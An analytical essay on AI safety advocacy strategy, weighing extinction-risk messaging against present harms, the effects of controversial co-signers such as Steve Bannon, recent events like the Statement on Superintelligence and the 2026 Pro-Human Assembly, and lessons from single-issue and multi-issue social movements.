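*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that AI safety groups start with the message least likely to get people to act. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is somewhat unfair because signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest, but the town was much smaller than London.

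The essay praises ControlAI, a small campaign group that used warnings of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures, and it doesn't argue that advocates should drop the subject. But it favors reaching the wider public through harms people can already see. Testing, incident reporting and independent oversight are useful against both present and future dangers, so a public that demands them because of present harms could keep them in place against future ones.

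The essay's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. After the death of the teenager Molly Russell, which a coroner attributed partly to online content, public anger helped produce a law much broader than her case, and ministers have kept adding to it. The precedent supports the claim that a law can grow, but this one grew to cover more online services and more kinds of harmful content. Extending a law from chatbots to the training of superintelligence would be a larger step, and the essay itself calls that step unproven.

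It also cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in public concern about losing control of AI, from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. That claim looks doubtful, because Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe the concern as steady at around 60 per cent. The figures may come from different questions, but the reported fall is weak evidence that talking about extinction has backfired.

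Other people in AI safety think talk of unrelated harms is mostly a distraction. They think the hard part is getting listeners to understand a few unfamiliar facts: companies are trying to build AI more capable than any human, nobody knows how to control such a system reliably, and competition makes it difficult for any company or country to stop alone. Listeners easily go back to thinking about chatbots, and a campaigner who spends time talking about chatbots makes that more likely. MIRI, for example, refuses to combine its demand with other issues.

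The two sides disagree partly because they want different laws. If incident reports and outside audits would greatly reduce the danger, advocates need votes more than understanding, and the Engagious results suggest that people will support such rules for almost any reason. Some opponents of a wider message believe that only drastic measures would be enough, such as strict limits on computing hardware or a pause agreed with China. Few politicians would back such measures without believing in the danger, so a large coalition drawn by other concerns would help much less.

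The two sides could also compromise on the order of a message. Engagious recommends starting with present harms, then telling the Hugging Face story, describing future catastrophes and finally proposing rules. It did not report testing this order against a script that began with the Hugging Face story. Such a script might suit both sides, since the incident has already happened and illustrates the problem that catastrophic-risk advocates most want people to understand.

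## How controversial partners affect reputation

People also judge an argument by who makes it. A demand for audits may sound different coming from a computer scientist, a union president or Steve Bannon, who served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from Congress. When advocates sign a statement alongside someone like Bannon, people's opinion of him may improve or worsen their opinion of the statement and its other signers.

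### What a name adds

Few people have a settled view on who should audit frontier models, so many will judge the idea by who supports it, a shortcut political scientists call a cue. People who like the supporter may assume that the proposal suits people like them, while people who dislike the supporter may suspect a hidden purpose. If two known enemies support the same proposal, people may decide that the issue isn't partisan. This judgment about whose side the issue belongs to is separate from treating a surprising endorsement as evidence that a bill is sound.

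The overall effect depends on who is listening and which names they hear. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prominent conservative and a prominent progressive both sign a demand for audits. Hearing a liked name raises support by 3 percentage points, and hearing a disliked one lowers it by 10. People who lean towards neither party don't react to either name. The general public is 40 per cent conservative, 40 per cent progressive and 20 per cent neither. Each party's primary voters are 80 per cent its own side, 10 per cent the other side and 10 per cent neither.

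| What the press reports | Republican primary voters | General public | Democratic primary voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conservative | +1.4 | −2.8 | −7.7 |
| Only the progressive | −7.7 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Both, and the two reactions add up | −6.3 | −5.6 | −6.3 |
| Both, and everyone decides the issue is above party (+3 for all) | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Reporting only the conservative's name helps where admirers outnumber detractors by more than ten to three, and not otherwise. Reporting both names has either the best or the worst result among the general public, depending on how people interpret the pair. With these numbers, it helps if more than about 65 per cent of the public sees the pair as a sign that the issue is nonpartisan.

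### Experiments with endorsements

The example gives disliked names more influence than liked ones because of a finding in *Polarizing Cues* (2012), by the political scientist Stephen Nicholson. He ran survey experiments on immigration and housing foreclosures around the 2008 presidential election. Some participants learned that a party leader, such as Barack Obama or John McCain, supported a proposal, and others saw the proposal without a name. Support from the other party's leader turned people against the proposal, but support from their own party's leader did not win them over.

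Leaders whom people like can be more persuasive than that. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump held a liberal position on an issue and others that he held a conservative one. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he held. Trump may be an exception, so Bannon may not have the same influence.

The best evidence on unlikely partners comes from the pandemic. For *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (2022), Alexandra Flores and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in seven countries, including the United States. Participants judged a policy that the researchers attributed to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. People favoured policies attributed to their own side over the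 same policies attributed to the other side. Policies attributed to the coalition or the experts had wider support than those attributed to one side.

That is encouraging for advocates who want signers from both parties. But a coalition of ordinary politicians differs from a pair of notorious enemies, and the experts also attracted wide support. Geoffrey Hinton's signature may give a campaign much of the benefit of joint signatures from Bannon and a Democrat, at less risk.

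In 2020 the two main candidates for governor of Utah, Spencer Cox and Chris Peterson, appeared together in advertisements and promised to respect the election result. Jan Voelkel and colleagues later included one of the advertisements in an experiment with more than 32,000 Americans, which compared 25 ways of reducing hostility between the parties. The advertisement reduced hostility, but so did nearly all the other methods. The experiment didn't test whether seeing the candidates together could make people support a policy.

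### Radical allies

Some partners are controversial because they are more extreme than the advocates, who sometimes hope to look reasonable by comparison. Researchers call the extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect of radical flanks in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022).

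One experiment was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which the researchers described the same way each time, and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and demands varied. When the second group used radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison. They then identified with it and supported it more.

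Radical demands alone did not have this effect, so calls to ban superintelligence may not make audits look mild. We can also infer little about Bannon from the experiments, because people who dislike him usually object to his politics on other subjects.

A British study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so other news could explain some of the change.

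Radicals can still damage the movement as a whole. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on extreme protests, such as blocking highways. In all six, the protests lowered support for the movements behind them, and in five they also lowered support for the movements' causes. A moderate group may therefore gain supporters even as support for the policy it wants falls.

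Moderates also need people to see them as separate from the radicals. This was easy in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, because participants read about two distinct groups. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could be seen as separate from a protest movement that their own donors had helped create. Few people outside the field know its organisations well enough to tell them apart, and opponents could point to the shared funding. Leicht recalls that the field's reputation suffered badly after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor who was later convicted of fraud.

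Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that opponents have for years used the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they must all have wanted that pause. Mowshowitz himself had refused to sign it. Staying off a controversial letter may therefore protect a group less than it hopes, which weakens the argument for avoiding controversial partners as well as the argument for joining them.

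### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's next major letter, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, had a deliberately varied list of signers. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that the organisers included Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck in an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters. Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The institute highlighted Bannon and Rice in its newsletter and presented the range of signers as evidence that both parties wanted AI rules.

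The press emphasized different names. O'Brien's headline for the Associated Press put Prince Harry and Meghan Markle first, followed by Bannon and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, named a similar group, and Bloomberg Government's headline named Prince Harry and Hinton. None of the three headlines included Rice, the Democratic official who was supposed to balance Bannon, so a Democrat who read only the first two would have seen Bannon's name but not Rice's.

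Several people whose signatures would have meant a lot did not sign. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed as non-signers Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Elon Musk and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but had not expected them to sign, because competition made them feel unable to stop.

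The statement's text was probably a larger obstacle for the executives than its other signers were. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei signed a milder statement in July 2026, along with more than 1,200 employees of AI companies. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. But the milder statement's signers were also much less controversial, so the comparison doesn't show whether the text or the signers mattered more.

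The critics Mowshowitz quotes objected to the policy, not the signers. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until that August, called the statement counterproductive. He didn't see how research could continue if nobody could build a superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. He also argued that a ban would fail without global coordination, and that a global body strong enough to enforce one would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

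Supporters replied that the public can reject something before experts have worked out the law. Tegmark compared the statement to early demands to ban child labour, which came before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the authors had probably included the condition about safety to win over people like Ball. But the condition provoked Ball, who said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence.

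Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures on the statement, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000 and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. However, people who sign a petition usually agree with it already. In the institute's own poll, 64 per cent agreed with the statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Nolan reported that the institute ran the poll alongside the letter, so it measured support for the policy and doesn't show whether Bannon, Rice or Prince Harry changed anyone's mind.

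Researchers could test how signatories affect the statement's reputation by showing people the same 30 words with Bannon's name, Rice's name, both, only scientists' names or no names. No such experiment on the statement seems to have been published, though one would be cheap to run.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute went further and put the rivals on the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Bernie Sanders spoke, and Bannon followed him. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate that several hundred people attended. Curi had reported the day before that the speakers would also include Senator Marsha Blackburn, several union leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety.

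Sanders said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risks and said, "we're trying to raise up above partisanship". Unlike in October 2025, the press reported on the pair. Stan, Curi, and Shepard and Birnbaum all named both men in their headlines about the event. Only Curi's preview also named Coxon in its headline, although as a former insider Coxon might have persuaded people who distrust both politicians.

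The speeches showed how little Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon agreed on. Curi (2026) wrote in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the event showed the limits of the new alliance.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act first? | Congress, and Trump through a treaty | Trump, by executive action, because a law would take too long |
| What should the United States do about China? | Agree with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Cut China off from American chips and technology |
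| What about Trump? | Called his ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" | Has a "quite different opinion" of him |

These differences matter because Bannon's plan depends on Trump. If Bannon is valuable to the advocates mainly because he can reach Trump and his supporters, an event where the previous speaker insulted Trump may not have been the best place for him to speak.

Besides superintelligence, the panels covered children's safety, automated weapons and bias against women. Two parents described conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Curi before the event that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good Kids Online Safety Act. A catastrophic-risk group that appeared at the event could expect reporters to ask about that trade too.

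It's hard to tell whether the event influenced anyone in power. Stan reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the next day, but did not link her decision to the event. Trump had called fears about existential risk "a hoax" the day before the event, and on the day itself Speaker Mike Johnson repeated that Congress could not impose a moratorium. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed a slowdown that weekend, so even a sudden change in the polls would have been hard to attribute to Sanders and Bannon.

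### The charge of Chinese influence

Critics also attacked the event by pointing to earlier associations. On April 30, Sanders had chaired a public meeting at the Capitol on existential risk and international cooperation. The speakers included Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, according to the university's own account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also took part. Fox News described both Chinese scholars as officials linked to China's science ministry. In July, Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate* (2026) accused Sanders and other progressives of giving China "unwitting assistance".

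In October the conservative writer Daniel Greenfield extended the charge to the September event. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, built the case from a series of links:

1. The Future of Life Institute organised the September event and had been involved in Sanders's April meeting.
2. The institute had proposed fellowships for research on how the United States and China could govern AI together.
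3. Xiaohu Zhu, a researcher at Nanjing University, endorsed the institute's "Human Statement", apparently the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
4. Zhu also belongs to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants a treaty with China and a global organisation with exclusive control over dangerous AI research.

Greenfield concludes that the movement's agenda extends to global governance and control of people's lives. But none of these links is evidence that China directed or paid for the event. Greenfield also doesn't show that speakers such as Bannon and the union leader Randi Weingarten support the coalition's plan, beyond the coalition's claim to have "engaged" Bannon.

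Bannon's speech is evidence against the charge, because a Chinese influence campaign would be unlikely to give a platform to someone who wanted to cut China off from American technology. Greenfield names Bannon as a participant but doesn't mention this demand. Greenfield also quotes a remark by Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, that people at AI companies deserve jail, and treats her as part of the same "anti-AI movement". So having a China hawk as a partner did not protect the others from the charge, and Greenfield did not distinguish moderates from radicals.

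The wider claim that China is behind American opposition to AI is also weak. Rosen cites an OpenAI report that Chinese accounts had used its models to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, but OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the accounts' own activity. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) reports that experts said it was far-fetched to think China was meaningfully driving the backlash. Samm Sacks, who studies technology in both countries, said that Chinese state media usually exploit arguments Americans are already having.

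A false accusation can still do harm. This one is likely to be most persuasive to national-security hawks, who already distrust any agreement with China and whose support advocates need for chip controls. Advocates who think a treaty is essential can't avoid the accusation completely, because they want the United States to negotiate with the Chinese government. Those who want only domestic audits have less reason to take on this dispute.

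### Signing together without appearing together

Controversial partners can support the same demand without appearing together or joining the same organisation. Someone who signs a statement endorses only its words and does not have to defend the other signatories' reasons. In October 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described one such statement as a request for adequate safety measures, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and sells advertising. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed it although he would have written something different.

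Speakers at a joint event become associated with what the others say that day, but partners in a joint organisation are associated for years, and the association extends to donors, staff and decisions. If Bannon and a safety group ran an organisation together, reporters could ask the group to answer for his comments on immigration or elections, and the group would have to defend him, criticise him or leave.

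Separate campaigns also let each signer speak to the people who trust them. In the invented example, if conservatives hear only about the conservative signer and progressives only about the progressive one, support among the general public rises by 2.4 points, nearly as much as when everyone decides that the issue is above party. Support still rises if some partisans also hear about the signer they dislike, as long as they number fewer than 30 per cent. A celebrity letter that makes national headlines will easily exceed that limit, but a technical letter to a Senate committee may not.

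The signers would have to publish the full list of names and describe the demand the same way to both audiences. Otherwise, a reporter who compared the two campaigns could accuse them of deception, which would hurt their reputation more than being photographed with a controversial partner.

This approach loses some of the benefit of appearing together, because voters who never see the two enemies side by side can't conclude that the issue is nonpartisan. Legislators still can, because their staff read the list of signers. The names on a letter also stay together after a scandal, whereas an organisation can expel a member.

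The case for a safety group keeping its distance is strongest when a partner, like Bannon, has a loyal audience, many enemies and little to contribute to daily lobbying. The case is weaker for a union whose staff need to plan with the group every week. Keeping a distance also depends on separate funding, because critics could present the two campaigns as one if they found that the same donor paid for both.

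## Single-issue and multi-issue organisations

A safety group has to decide how many issues to work on itself, as well as which partners to choose. It could ask only for audits of frontier models and still find allies in every faction, or it could also take up children's safety and jobs and hire staff for them. Historical research tends to support the narrow option, but the best-known study has serious weaknesses.

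### Gamson's 53 protest groups

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) explains that Gamson coded success by whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the campaign or its aftermath. Together, these two measures give four possible outcomes.

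| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents did not accept the group | Preemption | Collapse |

If Congress required audits of frontier models without consulting the safety groups, Gamson would call it "preemption", a term he uses in a sense unrelated to state laws. Most catastrophic-risk advocates would gladly welcome that outcome. If the groups got seats on advisory boards but no audits, that would be co-optation.

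*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 49 per cent of the groups it studied won most or all of the advantages they sought. Single-issue groups succeeded more often than multi-issue groups. United, centralised groups also did better, and so did groups that did not try to replace their opponents (as a revolutionary party tries to replace a government).

The coding may have favoured single-issue groups. A group that wins two of its five demands has achieved more than a group that wins its only demand, but it has not won "most or all" of what it wanted. Even one demand can be hard to score. A textbook chapter, also called *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, gives the example of the Townsend Movement, which in 1934 began campaigning for a pension of $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or older. It never got that pension but influenced the Social Security Act of 1935.

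Gamson also compared groups on one characteristic at a time, which can mislead. Revolutionaries usually want to change many things at once, so their failures could explain the poor record of multi-issue groups. Suppose that groups trying to replace their opponents never win, and that all other groups win 60 per cent of the time, however many issues they have. If 5 of 30 single-issue groups and 10 of 20 multi-issue groups are trying to replace their opponents, single-issue groups will win 50 per cent of the time and multi-issue groups 30 per cent, even though the number of issues has no effect.

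In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) used Gamson's published data to examine several group characteristics together. They found that not trying to replace opponents mattered most for success, followed by the number of alliances, the absence of factions, and specific and limited goals. This is the most useful result for AI groups because it separates a group's own agenda from the range of its allies. Groups did better with limited goals and also with many strong alliances, which is consistent with the view that a narrow organisation should ally widely. But the alliances may partly be a result of success, since a group that is already winning may attract more allies.

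Most of the reanalyses confirm at least part of what Gamson found, according to a later review, *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998). The exception is Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis. He found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and thought national crises mattered far more. If he was right, the AI incidents of summer 2026 may have done more for frontier rules than any choice about how to organise.

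A narrow agenda may help a group react quickly. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) examined how two American women's suffrage organisations responded to friendly and hostile conditions, using their periodicals from 1910 to 1930. It concluded that single-issue organisations respond more quickly. Two organisations are a very small sample, but speed would be valuable in AI policy.

### Niches and hybrids

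Research on lobbying offers another reason to specialise. In 1990 the political scientist William Browne reported that 92 per cent of 402 agricultural issues affected only one commodity, product or stage of production. Most farm groups concentrated on such issues and tried to avoid conflict. On this view, known as niche theory, a group does best by finding a subject where it has few rivals.

Many issues in Washington attract little lobbying. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, used lobbying reports from 1996 to examine a random sample of 137 issues. The median issue attracted 15 organisations, while eight issues attracted more than 300 each. The busiest 5 per cent of issues accounted for more than 45 per cent of the lobbying, and the quietest half for less than 3 per cent. A group that wants a few lines of text on a quiet issue may have substantial influence,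 which it would lose if 300 organisations were lobbying on the same issue.

Many groups now work on preemption of state AI laws, so a safety group that takes it up can't avoid conflict by limiting itself to a few issues. Niche theory also doesn't show that specialising causes success, because groups may choose issues with little competition where they expect to win.

Specialists may also be invited more often. *Institutionalized Pluralism* analysed how often 1,710 organisations appeared in Washington news reports, congressional hearings, court cases and other parts of policymaking. It argues that policymakers come to take for granted that certain organisations speak for a public group or point of view. A safety group could become the usual witness on loss of control, whereas a group with nine issues would have to compete with specialists on each. However, a group that testifies regularly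 may still fail to get a law passed.

The best evidence for mixing issues comes from protest. Heaney and Rojas (2014), in *Hybrid activism*, studied the American antiwar movement after September 11, 2001. Some of its organisations were hybrids, whose identity spanned more than one movement, such as a group of trade unionists against the war. People who had been active in other movements were more likely to join hybrids than people who had not. Hybrids also had more central positions in the movement's network and brought significantly more people to demonstrations. Heaney and Rojas found no evidence that hybrids lost credibility by not fitting one category, as earlier research had suggested they would.

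A hybrid AI group might be nurses campaigning for human control of AI, both in hospitals and in general. It could recruit nurses whom a safety nonprofit would never meet, and the nonprofit could work with it while keeping its own narrow focus. But Heaney and Rojas measured turnout, and a movement can draw large crowds without changing policy.

### The Anti-Saloon League

The campaign to ban alcohol in the United States shows how a single issue can give a minority power over elections. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, ran its own candidates on a platform that also covered other reforms, and never won much more than 2 per cent of the presidential vote. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, ran no candidates of its own and worked through Protestant churches to tell voters which candidate would vote "dry". It would back a dry candidate from either party, whatever his other opinions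 and even if he drank.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 100 vote only on alcohol, and the other 900 prefer the "wet" candidate by 480 to 420. If the 100 all vote for the "dry" candidate, he wins by 520 to 480. A bloc like this can decide any race in which it is larger than the margin among the other voters. If the Anti-Saloon League also took a position on tariffs and lost half of its 100 voters over it, those 50 might vote for the wet candidate, who would then win by 530 to 470.

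Politicians learned to fear the Anti-Saloon League. In 1905 it helped defeat Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had weakened a bill it wanted, though other Republicans won statewide that year. Its cause, Prohibition, attracted people who agreed on little else. Daniel Okrent's history *Last Call* (2010) describes an unspoken coalition of progressives, suffragists, populists, nativists and racists. Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917, and the states ratified it in 1919. The new federal income tax also helped by making the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, as did the war with Germany, which turned many people against German-American brewers.

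The League's method was better at winning votes than at persuading legislators. Many voted for Prohibition out of fear, Congress gave too little money to enforce it, and the country repealed it in 1933. A safety group that copied the League might get an audit law passed by legislators who didn't believe in the danger and wouldn't fund the auditors' regulator once the pressure eased.

### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

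Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. The group opposed driving after drinking but not drinking itself, so people who drank could support it. Its speakers were often bereaved parents, whom politicians of both parties found very hard to refuse. In 1984 President Reagan dropped his earlier opposition and signed a law that withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. By 1988 every state had complied.

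Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) drew its power from combining a narrow issue with people who had an obvious right to speak about it. The closest equivalents in AI politics are parents whose children died after using chatbots. Advocates focused on catastrophic risk also have a narrow issue, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no victims to speak about it.

A single-issue organisation can also broaden its aims without adding a second issue. Lightner left MADD in 1985 and later complained that it had become "neo-prohibitionist", more concerned with alcohol than with drunk drivers. A group that campaigns for "human control of AI" could similarly expand from opposing superintelligence to opposing everyday automation, such as self-checkout machines, under the same slogan.

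### The Sierra Club

The Sierra Club, one of the oldest American environmental groups, deliberately widened its agenda. In 2017 its director at the time, Michael Brune, argued under the title "To Change Everything, It Takes Everyone" that environmentalists could not defend nature by working only on environmental issues, and he linked pollution to economic policies that let businesses lower wages (Deseret News, 2025). The club now also works on issues including voting rights, criminal justice and reproductive health care. Some supporters had another reason for the change. When the civil rights leader Ben Jealous became director, NPR (2023) reported that many environmentalists thought the movement had to acknowledge its history of excluding people before it could make progress.

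The club has since lost 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, leaving about 1.6 million. It has also had three rounds of layoffs since 2022 while trying to close a projected $40 million deficit. These figures come from a New York Times investigation, excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*.

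People disagree about the cause. *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, blames the club's decision to widen its agenda, though its leaders stand by the change. The club's own survey partly supports the critics. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Social justice wrecks the Sierra Club* (2025), members said they supported racial justice but ranked climate change first among their priorities and racism tied for last. More than half worried that the shift would distract from protecting the environment and alienate conservatives.

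But worried members don't necessarily leave, and the club had other problems in the same years, including allegations of sexual misconduct. The count also started from an unusual high. Donations had surged during Donald Trump's first term, and some of those donors would probably have left after he lost in 2020 whatever the club did. His defeat can't fully explain the decline, since managers still described a "downward spiral" in June 2025, when he was back in office. A fair test would compare the club with environmental groups that grew just as fast during his first term but kept a narrow agenda.

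An organisation that has a wide agenda from the start can still succeed. The British campaign group 38 Degrees works on issues including the environment, the health service and media reform. Nonprofit Quarterly's *From Building the Actions to Being in the Moment* reports that by January 2014, about five years after it began, the group had more than two million members, around six times as many as Britain's three main parties combined. Its members knew they were joining a group with many causes, while many Sierra Club members had joined to protect nature. Joining an online campaign group takes little effort, though, so legislators may discount the membership figure.

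### What the AI groups work on

The main AI safety groups have chosen very different remits.

| Organisation | Main work | Own agenda |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | An international pause in training the most powerful general-purpose AI | One issue |
| ControlAI | Persuading legislators to prevent extinction from superintelligence | One issue |
| Encode | Frontier rules, deepfakes, and the safety of children and young people | Several AI issues |
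| ARI | Federal AI policy, including frontier safety, state powers, children and chip exports | Several AI issues |
| Future of Life Institute | AI, including autonomous weapons, along with nuclear weapons and biotechnology | Several technologies |

A multi-issue group can move towards catastrophic risk as well as away from it. ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes before it focused on superintelligence. Encode began in 2020 by opposing a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments, often made by algorithms, and later co-sponsored SB 1047.

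A wide remit doesn't prevent a group from making a narrow demand. The Future of Life Institute has the widest remit of the five, yet it organised the 30-word statement on superintelligence. A single-issue organisation can still worry about how it is seen on other issues. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the group absolutely must avoid the partisan divide that formed over climate change.

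### Many members and one issue

MIRI wants the largest possible coalition behind a single goal, a ban on superintelligence. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why. Some people had urged MIRI to oppose AI art or robotic weapons as well, arguing that "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". MIRI refused because it wants the coalition to include people who disagree about AI art, drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools. It holds that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity", though members can work on those other issues elsewhere.

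MIRI compares this to the Cold War. Each side considered the other a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear war as a different kind of danger, so they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate on non-proliferation.

Modest evidence supports combining a varied membership with one message. Ozden and Glover's *What makes a protest movement successful* finds some evidence that diverse participants help protest movements, though the evidence for large numbers and nonviolence is stronger. Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?* lists a clear, consistent message among the factors that may help but have little research behind them.

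MIRI has little to offer partners. A union that joins gets protection from a danger its leaders may doubt, and it would get the same protection if it stayed out and let others do the work. The Anti-Saloon League could manage without making concessions because it had its own voters who cared about alcohol above everything else, whereas few voters yet care that much about superintelligence.

The Cold War comparison also supports MIRI less than it seems to. Both superpowers already believed that nuclear weapons could destroy them, while MIRI still has to persuade most of its possible partners that AI could. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a package, in which countries that renounced nuclear weapons got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, though all its terms concerned nuclear technology. An equivalent for AI might be a treaty that bans superintelligence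 and shares the benefits of safer systems, which MIRI could accept without taking a position on AI art.

### A portfolio of separate organisations

Leicht argues for creating many safety organisations, each suited to a different political camp. He expects employees of AI companies to donate large sums to political causes after their companies go public, and points out that these donors disagree widely. Some want the most powerful models kept inside the companies, others want them tested in public use, and some favour nationalisation.

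Politicians also differ in whom they will listen to. An unconventional Republican may not trust a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology might support narrow rules for frontier AI but avoid the usual advocates of regulation. A left-wing populist would refuse to meet groups with ties to AI companies. Leicht argues that if each camp had its own organisation, they could fight over the rest of an AI bill and leave the safety rules intact. He also wants the organisations to compete, because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best.

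The history of the civil rights movement gives this some support. Fuller describes how one organisation won court cases, another brought in young people for sit-ins and a third sponsored the Freedom Rides against segregated transport. Probably none of them could have achieved alone what the movement did. But they shared an aim and differed mainly in methods. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's variety works because its members also share an aim, to slow and reverse warming. Leicht's donors disagree about the aim, so their organisations could lobby for incompatible laws. He accepts this and would prefer fights between safety groups to a strong consensus on weakly held beliefs.

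Leicht calls the organisations "uncorrelated bets", which may be an advantage or a disadvantage depending on what advocates need to win. Suppose one organisation with one strategy has a 50 per cent chance of persuading both parties and otherwise persuades neither. Two organisations with independent 50 per cent chances, one for each party, would persuade at least one party 75 per cent of the time but both only 25 per cent of the time. Having two organisations is therefore better if advocates mainly want a sympathetic presidential candidate in at least one party, and worse if they need votes from both parties for a Senate bill. Leicht would reply that an organisation suited to its audience has a better chance than a general one. If each had a 75 per cent chance, they would persuade both parties 56 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the single organisation.

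The most damaging objection is that donors who fund an organisation in every political camp would look to outsiders like they were seeking power. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and favours its own people for jobs. Outsiders can't easily check its intentions, so they judge it by the power it gains and push back.

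Leicht thinks a portfolio would reduce this suspicion, because groups that really disagree don't look like one influence campaign. He also thinks it would be harder to target with counterspending than a single cluster of groups. He says the best political operatives won't take tactical orders from safety funders, so donors would have to give up some control. That is a serious answer if the operatives are free to oppose their funders in public, but if they aren't, one leaked email could discredit every organisation in the portfolio.

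Other critics think the portfolio would waste scarce money and talent. As Leicht presents their view, Democrats will lead any regulation of technology, and no Democrat can win against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so donors should put everything into one well-run strategy. He replies that once a group has found a message that works and a few politicians who will stick to it, more spending brings diminishing returns, because most of it goes into elections that are very hard to swing. New organisations also need time to test messages and earn trust in Washington, so donors who wait until 2028 to create them will be too late for that year's primaries.

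### One organisation with several issues

The remaining design is one large organisation that works on children, jobs and other AI issues but keeps catastrophic risk as its main concern. ARI is probably the closest existing example. Such an organisation can stay busy and useful to legislators when no frontier AI bill is advancing. It can also recruit people with different worries, as the hybrid antiwar organisations did, and its staff can resolve conflicts between issues before negotiating with others.

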